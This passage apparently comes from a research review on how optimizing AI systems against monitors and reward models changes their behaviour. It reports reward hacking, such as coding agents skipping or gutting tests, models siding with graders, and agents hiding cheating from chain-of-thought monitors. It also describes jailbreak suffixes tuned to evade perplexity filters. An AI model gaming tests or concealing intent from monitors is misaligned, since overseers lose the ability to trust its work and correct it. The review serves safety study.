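TextFooler flipped 99 percent of the same reviews, and raters found the sentiment unchanged in 93 percent of the flipped ones. This is compatible with what Morris and colleagues found, because the raters judged only sentiment, and a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognizably negative. Many small edits pass if they only have to preserve the reader's overall verdict, but few do if they have to preserve the exact meaning. Mozes and colleagues also found that reviews read less naturally as the share of replaced words grew, but the correlation was only −0.31, so the size of the edit accounted for about a tenth of the variation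 in naturalness.

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts of at most 50 words. Nine word-based attacks, published between 2018 and 2021, had altered up to 40 percent of the words in film and service reviews. Participants first judged a shuffled set of five altered and five original texts. Later they tried to find the altered words, knowing how many there were, and compared altered texts with the originals. The table gives the main results and shows how each judgement varied with the share of words changed.

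| Judgement | Altered texts | Original texts | As more words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader suspected a computer had altered the text | 60% | 21% | Suspicion rose |
| Reader's sentiment label matched the correct one | 72% | 89% | No relation |
| Clarity of meaning (1 to 4) | 2.60 | 3.44 | Clarity fell |
| Meaning kept, next to the original (1 to 4) | 2.11 | – | Rating fell |
| Altered words the reader picked out, number unknown | 45% | – | No relation |
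| Reader reported grammatical errors | 39% | – | Fewer reports |

Edit size was therefore related to how odd and unclear a text seemed, but not to whether the edit had changed the right answer. The number of changed words is a poor guide to how much an edit matters to a reader.

Suspicion rose with edit size, although readers did not pick out a larger share of the altered words. This can happen because larger edits give a reader more chances to become suspicious, even if no single word is easier to spot. If a reader notices each altered word half the time, they will notice at least one in 50 percent of texts with one altered word and in 88 percent of texts with three. It is harder to explain why the human participants reported fewer grammar errors in heavily altered texts, since an automatic checker found more.

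Most of these edits changed few words but were still conspicuous to people, so a human reader and a classifier would monitor better together than either would alone. That conclusion applies to substitutions, because a reader can see the swapped word and may find it odd. A reader can't notice a deleted sentence without having the original. Dyrmishi and colleagues caution that people may perceive insertions and deletions differently. The coding agent that stops announcing its plan to alter a test is making a deletion, and these surveys provide no evidence that a reader would find its reasoning suspicious.

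### Searching without asking for natural text

A search that isn't required to produce readable text tends to produce gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) studied an attack that adds a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request and adjusts the string over 500 steps until a chat model stops refusing. The edit is short and leaves the original request unchanged, but it is very large on the likelihood measure because almost no ordinary text resembles the string.

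This makes the attack easy to catch with a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set. On five chat models, at most 1 percent of requests with an added string got through the filter.

They also tried a filter that checks text ten tokens at a time, because perplexity is an average and a long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one. If someone adds 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000 to 500 tokens of normal text with a perplexity of 20, the perplexity of the whole rises only to about 25. A ten-token window inside the added string still has a perplexity of 10,000.

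The plain filter also flagged 6 percent of ordinary instructions on average and the windowed filter 9 percent, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that rejects what it flags. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, nevertheless lists a low false-positive rate as an advantage of perplexity filters, on the grounds that legitimate inputs are rarely improbable. The measured rates give that claim little support at the threshold Jain and colleagues used. A looser threshold would flag fewer innocent requests, but it would also let attackers use less probable text.

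An attacker who knows about the filter can add fluency to the objective. Jain and colleagues did this by giving low perplexity part of the weight in the search. With a tenth of the weight on fluency, nearly all the strings passed the plain filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. With more weight on fluency, the attack did worse than the same request with nothing added. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 raised average success from 32 to 52 percent and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17 to 32 percent. At 5 tokens, success fell to 34 percent.

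These results depended on the optimizers of 2023, which could not easily satisfy two demands at once by changing tokens one by one. Jain and colleagues made the same point, and the 2024 survey called for attacks designed specifically to defeat such defences. More recent work suggests that the protection does not extend to fluent attacks. *MemPoison* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents' stored memory, found that perplexity filtering alone worked less well against more natural-looking text unless the filter was strict enough to harm ordinary use.

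Gibberish strings are also weak evidence about what training would do to a policy, because a policy learns only from its own outputs. If a 20-token string has a perplexity of 10,000 under a model, its probability under that model is one in 10⁸⁰, so the model would in practice never produce it by chance. Training could reach such text only through a long series of intermediate steps, each of which would have to raise the reward or at least not lower it much.

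### Did attackers choose small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers, not attackers, had set the rule that changes must be small. They described a range of attackers, from one who must make a change nobody can detect to one who can submit anything at all. In between are attackers who must keep the content of a given input, produce something that doesn't look suspicious, or deliver a payload such as an advertisement or a working virus. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case.

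The examples of real evasion that Gilmer and colleagues give mostly involve large changes. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with an obvious alteration. Spammers design images from scratch to get past text filters. Malware authors encrypt the harmful part of a program and randomize the code that decrypts it. Researchers often motivated their work with subtly altered stop signs, but Gilmer and colleagues observed that an attacker who wanted to confuse a self-driving car could knock the sign over.

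An attacker may not need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unedited inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. The counterpart in training is filtering the base model's outputs.

They also ran a small experiment to test how well a defence against small changes works when the attacker ignores the limit. They took a classifier of handwritten digits that had withstood many attempts to fool it with bounded pixel changes, and drew a line at a random angle across each digit. A person can still read the digit, but it took a median of only six tries to produce an error. For this classifier, large changes that caused errors were easier to find than small ones, and finding them required no knowledge of how the classifier worked.

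The argument is less convincing as a claim about all attackers. Gilmer and colleagues themselves praise earlier research on spammers who deliberately misspelled words that filters associated with spam, which is a small edit that real attackers chose. Lowd and Meek's cost function explains this choice, since the spammer needs the rest of the message to stay as it is. Attackers try to limit their own effort and the loss of whatever they want to deliver. They therefore make small edits when every alteration spoils the product, and large ones when the audience doesn't care or a different product works just as well.

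Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, also dissented on one point. He argued that, for security, the number of errors a classifier makes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. One simple method of making small changes to images is very likely to cause an error in most undefended models. On that view, optimizers can favour small edits because they are reliable, even when larger changes are allowed. The argument is strong for images, where an attacker can calculate which way to adjust every pixel, but weaker for text, because few synonym swaps survived once Morris and colleagues required them to preserve meaning.

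Work on language models has since moved away from the rule that limits the size of a change. Jain and colleagues argue that invisible changes have little value when no person checks a model's inputs, and they propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. So the many small edits in the earlier literature are poor evidence that optimization favors them. Training a policy against a monitor may still not produce wholesale change, because training on a model's own samples tends to keep it close to the base model.

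In games, a policy can be trained with no incentive to stay close to normal behaviour. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained policies to beat KataGo, a Go program, and won more than 97 percent of games against it at superhuman settings. The policies won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well. Their strategy was a wholesale change from ordinary strong play. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and versions of KataGo trained to withstand the attack were still vulnerable.

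KataGo is an opponent, not a monitor, and the adversary only had to win. A model trained against a monitor usually also has to do a useful task, which rules out many strange strategies. Still, the Go result shows that optimizing against a fixed, very capable system can produce a strategy that would generally fail against other competent opponents. The strategy was also simple enough for human experts to learn and use without a computer's help, so a wholesale change isn't necessarily hard for a person to understand.

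Language models have made another kind of large change easy, which is rewriting a text in a different genre. A search that swaps one word at a time has to go through awkward text to get there, but a language model can write fluently in the new genre from the start. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that when a Claude model optimized training data against a safety screen, the data that passed was mostly fiction and role-play.

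## Does reward hacking drift gradually or jump to a new strategy?

A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because people cannot rate every answer, developers use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a language model into an assistant. Training against a reward model is much like training against a monitor that gives a graded score. Training favours whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

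### True quality rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how the real quality of a policy's answers changes as the policy earns higher scores from a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

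The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score R, set to zero for the initial policy, followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

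The gold score can fall only if the proxy is systematically wrong about the answers the policy has moved toward. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and of equal variance, the gold score would rise by 1 point on average for every 2 points of proxy score, however far the policy went.

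Larger proxies slowed the decline, and more training data generally raised the gold score. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy was the same with or without it. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, so they can look like gradual drift even when the answers to individual prompts change abruptly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, although the proxy score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Each answer was entirely different from the last. Reinforcement learning adjusts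 probabilities more continuously, but a smooth average could hide the same kind of switching there.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula still fitted the results, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop the decline, so excess length was at most part of the problem.

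Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the improvement in true quality is no greater than

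σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The improvement can grow with the square root of K at first, as Gao and colleagues observed, but the data set a ceiling, and moving further only adds the risk of exploiting errors. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that ceiling by at most 0.7 nats, about as much as doubling n adds to the distance in best-of-n selection.

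Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. If something similar holds for monitors trained on labelled examples, collecting more examples will only slowly increase how much optimization a monitor can withstand.

### A high score at almost no distance

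Staying close to the base model keeps a policy safe, as these curves might suggest, only if the reward model's enormous errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the reward as true usefulness plus an error, which is heavy-tailed if the chance of its exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit and is no more useful than the base model.

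Suppose the chance of an error larger than x under the base model is 1/x² for any x above 1, and the error is independent of how useful the answer is. The average error is then 2. A new policy behaves like the base model except that it raises the probability of producing answers with errors above a threshold t to 10/t.

| Threshold t | Base model's chance of a larger error | New policy's chance | Average error under new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
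|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% | 22 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 22 | 0.0013 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.0001% | 22 | 0.00002 |

The average reward rises by 20 points in every row, entirely because of error, while the distance shrinks toward zero across the rows. With a light-tailed error, the same increase would require a much larger distance. If the chance of an error above x were e⁻ˣ, it would take at least 17 nats.

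This change is therefore tiny as measured by KL divergence. But the few altered answers may be nothing like what the policy wrote before, so the change can also be seen as wholesale but very rare. If 0.01 percent of answers are altered, someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen answers has about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one altered answer.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. The scores of random token sequences and of text written by a language model looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for token strings that the larger model scored too highly. A policy that used the best string they found 1 percent of the time would diverge from its base model by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. Such a small gain for such a large divergence suggests that this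 reward model did not offer the shortcut the proof describes.

Training might not find the shortcut even where it exists, because the policy would almost never sample an answer with a probability of one in 10 billion. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. A bounded reward also rules out the extreme case, and most monitors give bounded scores, such as a flag or a rating from 0 to 10. The result is more worrying for rewards without a ceiling, such as profit.

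### Measuring where a policy ends up

KL divergence can also miss a large change when a policy makes many decisions in a row. Developers usually use it to compare the new policy's choices with the base policy's in the same situation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the situations the two policies reach. It uses the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends in each state, or taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less.

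In a simple model of insulin dosing, each decision moves a patient's blood glucose up or down by one unit, and the base policy makes both equally likely. A policy that saves on insulin lets the level rise 55 percent of the time, which differs from the base policy by only 0.005 nats per decision. After 1,000 decisions, the base policy leaves the level within about 62 units of where it started in 95 percent of cases, while the insulin-saving policy leaves it 100 units higher on average. A third policy could make a rise 55 percent likely on odd-numbered decisions and a fall 55 percent likely on even-numbered ones. It would also differ from the base policy by 0.005 nats per decision, but would do no harm. Measuring how much each policy's choices differ from the base policy's therefore cannot distinguish the harmful policy from the harmless one, because they differ in their cumulative effect on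 blood glucose.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy reward included the cost of insulin. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. They trained policies with penalties on each kind of distance in this simulator and in simulators of road traffic and a pandemic. The table shows the true reward for the best version of each penalty, where higher is better.

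| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on choices | Penalty on states reached | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |

In the glucose simulator, the penalty on choices prevented disaster but did not improve on the base policy. The penalty on states achieved 86 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. The two penalties differed much less in the traffic simulator.

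Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend replacing KL divergence with χ² divergence, which averages the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base policy's and subtracts 1. Compared with KL divergence, it penalizes outputs that the base policy almost never produces much more. In the example of rare, enormous errors, the KL divergence falls toward zero across the three rows, while the χ² divergence stays at about 100. With still heavier tails, however, the χ² divergence could also shrink to zero.

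The penalties on choices and on states are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that take many steps. A coding agent that edits a test early in a long run may make only one unusual choice, but everything it does afterwards takes place in a project with a broken test.

### When one exploit takes over

The traffic simulator also produced an obvious change of strategy. The designers rewarded high average speed, which goes with short journeys when people drive normally. The trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, which human drivers almost never do. Traffic on the highway then flowed freely while the cars stuck behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

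Gao and colleagues saw no such break in their curves, but they warned against assuming the curves would continue. Their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the team thought more capable models might bring sudden changes. They also cited Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who had found sharp transitions in some environments.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., March 2025) describes a later change of strategy, in a frontier reasoning model that OpenAI was training on coding tasks. The model discovered two exploits that worked on almost any problem. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. Both spread to nearly every training environment. The pressure toward them came from the tests, not from a monitor.

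A cheat can seem to appear suddenly even when its odds grow at a constant rate. Suppose it starts at one run in 10,000 and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.28. It takes 28 steps to reach 10 percent of runs, and a developer who samples a few runs at a time will probably see nothing for most of that period. It then takes only 18 more steps to reach 90 percent, while the distance from the base model grows from 0.6 to 8 nats.

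An exploit this common is hard to miss. If it appears in 80 percent of runs, someone who reads five at random will almost certainly see it, probably several times. The same odd commands will turn up in otherwise unrelated tasks, so people can search for them with a simple rule and block the exploit everywhere with a single repair to the test system.

A cheat that fits only one problem gives a reader none of these advantages. If a hundred such cheats each appeared in one run out of 1,000, together they would affect up to 10 percent of runs, but none would form a visible pattern. A reader also has to know the problem to recognize the cheat, because a program that looks up its answers in a table may be a sensible solution to one task and a way of memorizing the tests in another. As developers fix the general exploits they notice, a larger share of the remaining cheats fit only one problem.

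Reading the model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating because the reasoning may state a purpose that the code does not reveal. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitor the training run. It caught 60 percent of the cheats when it saw only the model's actions, and 95 percent when it also read the reasoning. These figures come from a model that had not been trained against the monitor. When Baker and colleagues added such training in another experiment, the results were less reassuring.

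Discouraging one kind of cheating can also change which kinds remain. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and told them, with increasing severity, not to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent, and the remaining cheats shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more after being warned. The experiment changed the models' instructions, not their training. The shift could have happened without any model inventing a new strategy, because probing would make up more of the remaining cheats if the warnings suppressed web searches more than probing.

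Cheating can spread quickly between agents even when nobody updates their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The agents' behaviour changed because their input changed, while their policy for any given input stayed the same, so a developer who measured only the distance from the base model would have recorded zero.

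### Convincing a human grader

Optimization pressure can also act against human overseers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues compared language models before and after training with human feedback. The models answered questions about a passage (QuALITY) and wrote programs (APPS), and the researchers could check automatically whether the outputs were correct. They also recruited evaluators from universities and the freelancing site Upwork and gave them a few minutes to judge each output.

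After training, people approved of the models' outputs more often, but the outputs were no more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues also measured how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, using only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. This rate rose by 24 percentage points on question answering and by 18 on programming. They call it a false positive rate, but for a monitor looking for bad work, accepting a wrong answer is a false negative, so the evaluators' recall fell.

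Restricting the comparison to the same failed questions rules out the possibility that evaluators simply faced harder questions after training. The models had become better at presenting wrong answers. On the reading task, they selected or invented supporting evidence and gave consistent arguments for false conclusions. On the programming task, they made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for and wrote code that was harder to read. Some of their incorrect programs passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

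Wen and colleagues did not train the models to deceive, and the models still attempted the same tasks in recognizable ways, so in that sense their strategy changed little. But the argument accompanying an answer could be entirely new, which would make the edit distance large. The study compared models at the start and end of training, so we can't tell from its results whether persuasiveness grew steadily or appeared suddenly.

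### Siding with the grader

Testing a model at different points in training can reveal a gradual change that doesn't show in its ordinary outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI of whether a model sides with its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The researchers ran the test on checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

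In one experiment, two copies of a checkpoint were trained on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other was taught that these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Any difference in how often they broke the promise had to come from the documents.

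For an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the other copy. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, models also became more likely during training to adopt the grader's preferred coding style over the one users or developers preferred, though the strength of this trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left out the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run.

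Here, gradual drift makes a later jump possible. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows the grader may produce exactly the same outputs as one that follows its developers, so the edit distance between their answers and the KL divergence between their policies could both be zero. If the model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else, its behaviour can reverse. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as one kind of grader, so the same tendency could lead a model to adapt to what it believes a monitor flags.

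Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat increased its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 results may not apply to every training run, as vigji's null result on Olmo 3 suggests.

The models sometimes wrote openly about pleasing the grader, but they also tried to please it without saying so. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two checkpoints from the o3 run took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts and wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent. So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the model acted this way without writing about the grader.

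### How often current agents cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public comparison of cheating rates as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It tests 20 models in 25 scenarios and scores each model by the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was using.

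The table combines rates that Gray Swan published with other rates from its test that appeared in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
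| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Training a capable agent does not have to produce frequent cheating, since some of the strongest models have the lowest rates. The rates do not show whether a model cheats in one general way or in many specific ones, or how its behaviour changed during training. An agent with a rate of 8 percent could be cheating always in two scenarios or occasionally in 25, and those two cases would need different fixes.

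Any such count also depends on recognizing the cheats. For this reason, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, even though the institute's monitor reads both reasoning and actions and the institute checked it against cheats that people had identified. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also warns that more capable models could find methods that are harder to detect. A falling rate would then be good news only if the monitor caught as large a share of the cheats that used new methods as it had of earlier ones.

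## What happens to a chain of thought when its contents are penalized?

Baker and colleagues monitored a training run in which the monitor's verdicts had no effect on the reward. In a separate experiment, they made the verdicts part of the reward to find out whether an agent that stops writing about cheating also stops cheating.

### Penalizing a coding agent's reasoning

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), describes tasks in which an agent receives a partly written software project and must make all its unit tests pass. The agent alternates between reasoning in writing and acting, such as by viewing or editing files. A baseline agent was trained with a reward for passing the tests. A second agent was trained with the same reward, reduced whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning.

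The monitor was a language model that read only the agent's reasoning. The researchers hid the agent's actions from it to isolate the effect of supervising the reasoning. The agent could therefore satisfy the monitor while openly gutting a test.

The researchers identified cheating independently of this monitor, which let them sort attempts into honest solutions, cheats the monitor caught, and cheats it missed.

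The agent trained with the penalty solved more tasks honestly than the baseline agent and cheated less often. But it still learned to cheat, and the monitor's recall on its cheats fell to nearly zero.

Penalizing cheating that a monitor finds in the chain of thought can reduce both cheating and the monitor's recall. Suppose that 1,000 passing attempts include 400 honest solutions, 500 cheats that the agent announces in its reasoning and 100 that it doesn't. The monitor catches every announced cheat and nothing else, so its recall is 83 percent. If the penalty eliminates the announced cheats and keeps the ratio of honest solutions to unannounced cheats the same, cheating falls from 60 percent to 20 percent, and recall falls to zero. The KL divergence of the new distribution of attempts from the old one is only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

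The formula for the best policy under a penalty gives a more general version of this. Write z for the reasoning and a for the actions that follow it. The reward R depends only on the actions and the monitor's score M only on the reasoning, so the best policy is

π*(z, a) = π₀(z, a) · exp( (R(a) − λM(z)) / β ) / Z.

For any particular piece of reasoning, the factor containing M(z) is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cancels:

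π*(a | z) = π₀(a | z) · exp( R(a)/β ) / Z(z).

The penalty weight, λ, no longer appears. In this idealized setting, the penalty changes which reasoning the agent writes but not what it does after writing it. Cheating falls only because the agent cheated more often after reasoning that announced a cheat, and the penalty makes such reasoning rarer. In the example, a cheat follows innocent-looking reasoning 20 percent of the time, both before and after training. Training removes the runs in which the reasoning gave the cheat away.

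Further training can increase the share of cheats that the chain of thought doesn't mention. If such a cheat always passes the tests while an honest attempt sometimes fails, the test reward will reinforce the cheat, and the monitor won't counteract this.

### Using the monitor as a filter

A developer could instead leave the monitor out of training and use it to screen finished attempts. In rejection sampling, the agent retries a task until an attempt passes the monitor. Baker and colleagues compared the agents this way, allowing up to 32 attempts. The agent trained under the penalty did better at first, but the baseline agent overtook it about a quarter of the way into training.

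The reversal makes sense because the pressured agent learns to hide its intent during training. Early on, it still announces many of its remaining cheats, so it benefits from both the penalty and the filter. Later, the filter no longer catches its cheats. The baseline agent cheats more, but it has had no reason to stop announcing its cheats, so the filter can still remove them.

An agent that cheats more often can still give the developer more honest solutions if the monitor catches most of its cheating. Suppose that late in training the baseline agent announces a cheat in 90 percent of attempts, cheats silently in 2 percent and solves the task honestly in 8 percent. The monitor rejects only the announced cheats, so at least one of 32 attempts passes 97 percent of the time, and four out of five passing attempts are honest. A developer who keeps the first passing attempt therefore gets an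 honest solution on about 77 percent of tasks. If the pressured agent is honest in 60 percent of attempts and cheats silently in the rest, the monitor always accepts its first attempt, and the developer gets an honest solution on 60 percent of tasks.

Filtering takes many attempts, nearly ten per task on average for the baseline agent in this example. It also helps little on tasks that the agent almost never solves honestly, like the hard coding task earlier.

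### A small change on three measures

OpenAI published a sample of reasoning from each agent. The baseline agent wrote that it could make the test system skip every test, and then did so. The pressured agent went through several possible reasons why a counter had the wrong value, then replaced the failing check with a line that did nothing.

The samples come from different tasks, so the edit distance between them would mean little. But the pressured agent's reasoning still reads as ordinary debugging, if rather clipped, and not as a cipher or a new language. That suggests a small change in both wording and likelihood. The strategy hardly changed either. Both agents disabled a test in a few lines instead of repairing the program.

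The pressure greatly weakened the link between reasoning and action but did not remove it. A reader could predict the baseline agent's cheat from its plan, while the pressured agent's reasoning mostly suggested an honest repair. However, the last sentence of that reasoning mentioned adapting the test as an alternative to fixing the code, so a suspicious reader might have checked the test file.

Baker and colleagues cautioned that the exploits in this experiment were simple and that more complex ones may require explicit reasoning. An agent doesn't need a written plan to delete one check, but it might fail without one if it had to find a flaw in an unfamiliar grading system and combine several steps to exploit it. The recall result is therefore strong evidence about cheats an agent can carry out without working them through, but much weaker evidence about long schemes.

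### Can training restore the link?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced a similar failure in a much smaller model and then tried to undo it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They counted a program as a cheat if it passed those tests but failed others that the model had not seen. They selected a version that cheated often and hid the cheating, so its cheating rate does not show what such training usually produces.

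This version often described a general solution in its reasoning and then wrote a program that hard-coded the answers to the visible tests. The monitor flagged 1.4 percent of its cheats and 2.9 percent of its other programs, so a flagged program was less likely to be a cheat than an unflagged one.

The researchers then continued training with a reward for reasoning that helps predict the output, without involving the monitor. For reasoning z and output o in response to prompt x, the reward is

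(1/|o|) · [ ln π(o | x, z) − ln( average of π(o | x, zₖ) ) ],

where |o| is the length of the output and the average runs over all the chains of thought that the model wrote for the same prompt. If an output has a probability of 0.6 given its own reasoning and 0.2 on average across the group, the term in brackets is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the model would write the same program whatever its reasoning, the term is zero. Training concentrated on the least informative chains of thought, and a penalty discouraged the model from changing what it did after a given chain of thought, which could otherwise have become a private code.

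The table compares the result with a control that rewarded the model only for writing longer reasoning.

| Version of the model | Mean reasoning length (tokens) | Cheating | Honest passes | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Then rewarded for informative reasoning | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Then rewarded for length only | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

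Undetected cheats fell from about 85 percent of programs to about 17 percent. The length control hardly improved recall, so most of the gain did not come from writing more. But the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheats.

Anwar and colleagues also swapped chains of thought between the versions to find the source of the improvement. Most of it came from the new chains of thought, which the evasive version could already turn into correct code. The later training had penalized changes to how the model turns a chain of thought into code, so the stability of that step is partly by design. The swap still shows that the model could solve many of the problems honestly after training against the monitor. It had stopped writing the reasoning that led to honest solutions, much as the formula above would suggest.

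### Penalizing only the answer

Penalties on the final output can affect the chain of thought even when a developer never scores the reasoning, an effect called feedback spillover. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, a research post that summarizes a preprint by the same researchers, gives two reasons why this can happen.

Korbak and colleagues warned that training a model's answers to look safe may also make its reasoning look safe, because the same weights produce both.

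A penalty on the answer can also change the reasoning, because the model writes its answer after its reasoning and is more likely to mention something in the answer if the reasoning has just mentioned it. Suppose the model admits in its answer to using a leaked hint 60 percent of the time when its reasoning mentions the hint and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If the penalty for admitting it is one point, leaving the hint out of the reasoning raises the average reward by half a point, even though the reasoning itself isn't scored.

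Both routes are visible in the formula for the training update. Let T be the task reward, P the penalty on the output (zero or negative), z the reasoning and o the output. For a sampled run, the basic reinforcement learning update is proportional to

(T + P) · ∇ ln π(z) + (T + P) · ∇ ln π(o | z),

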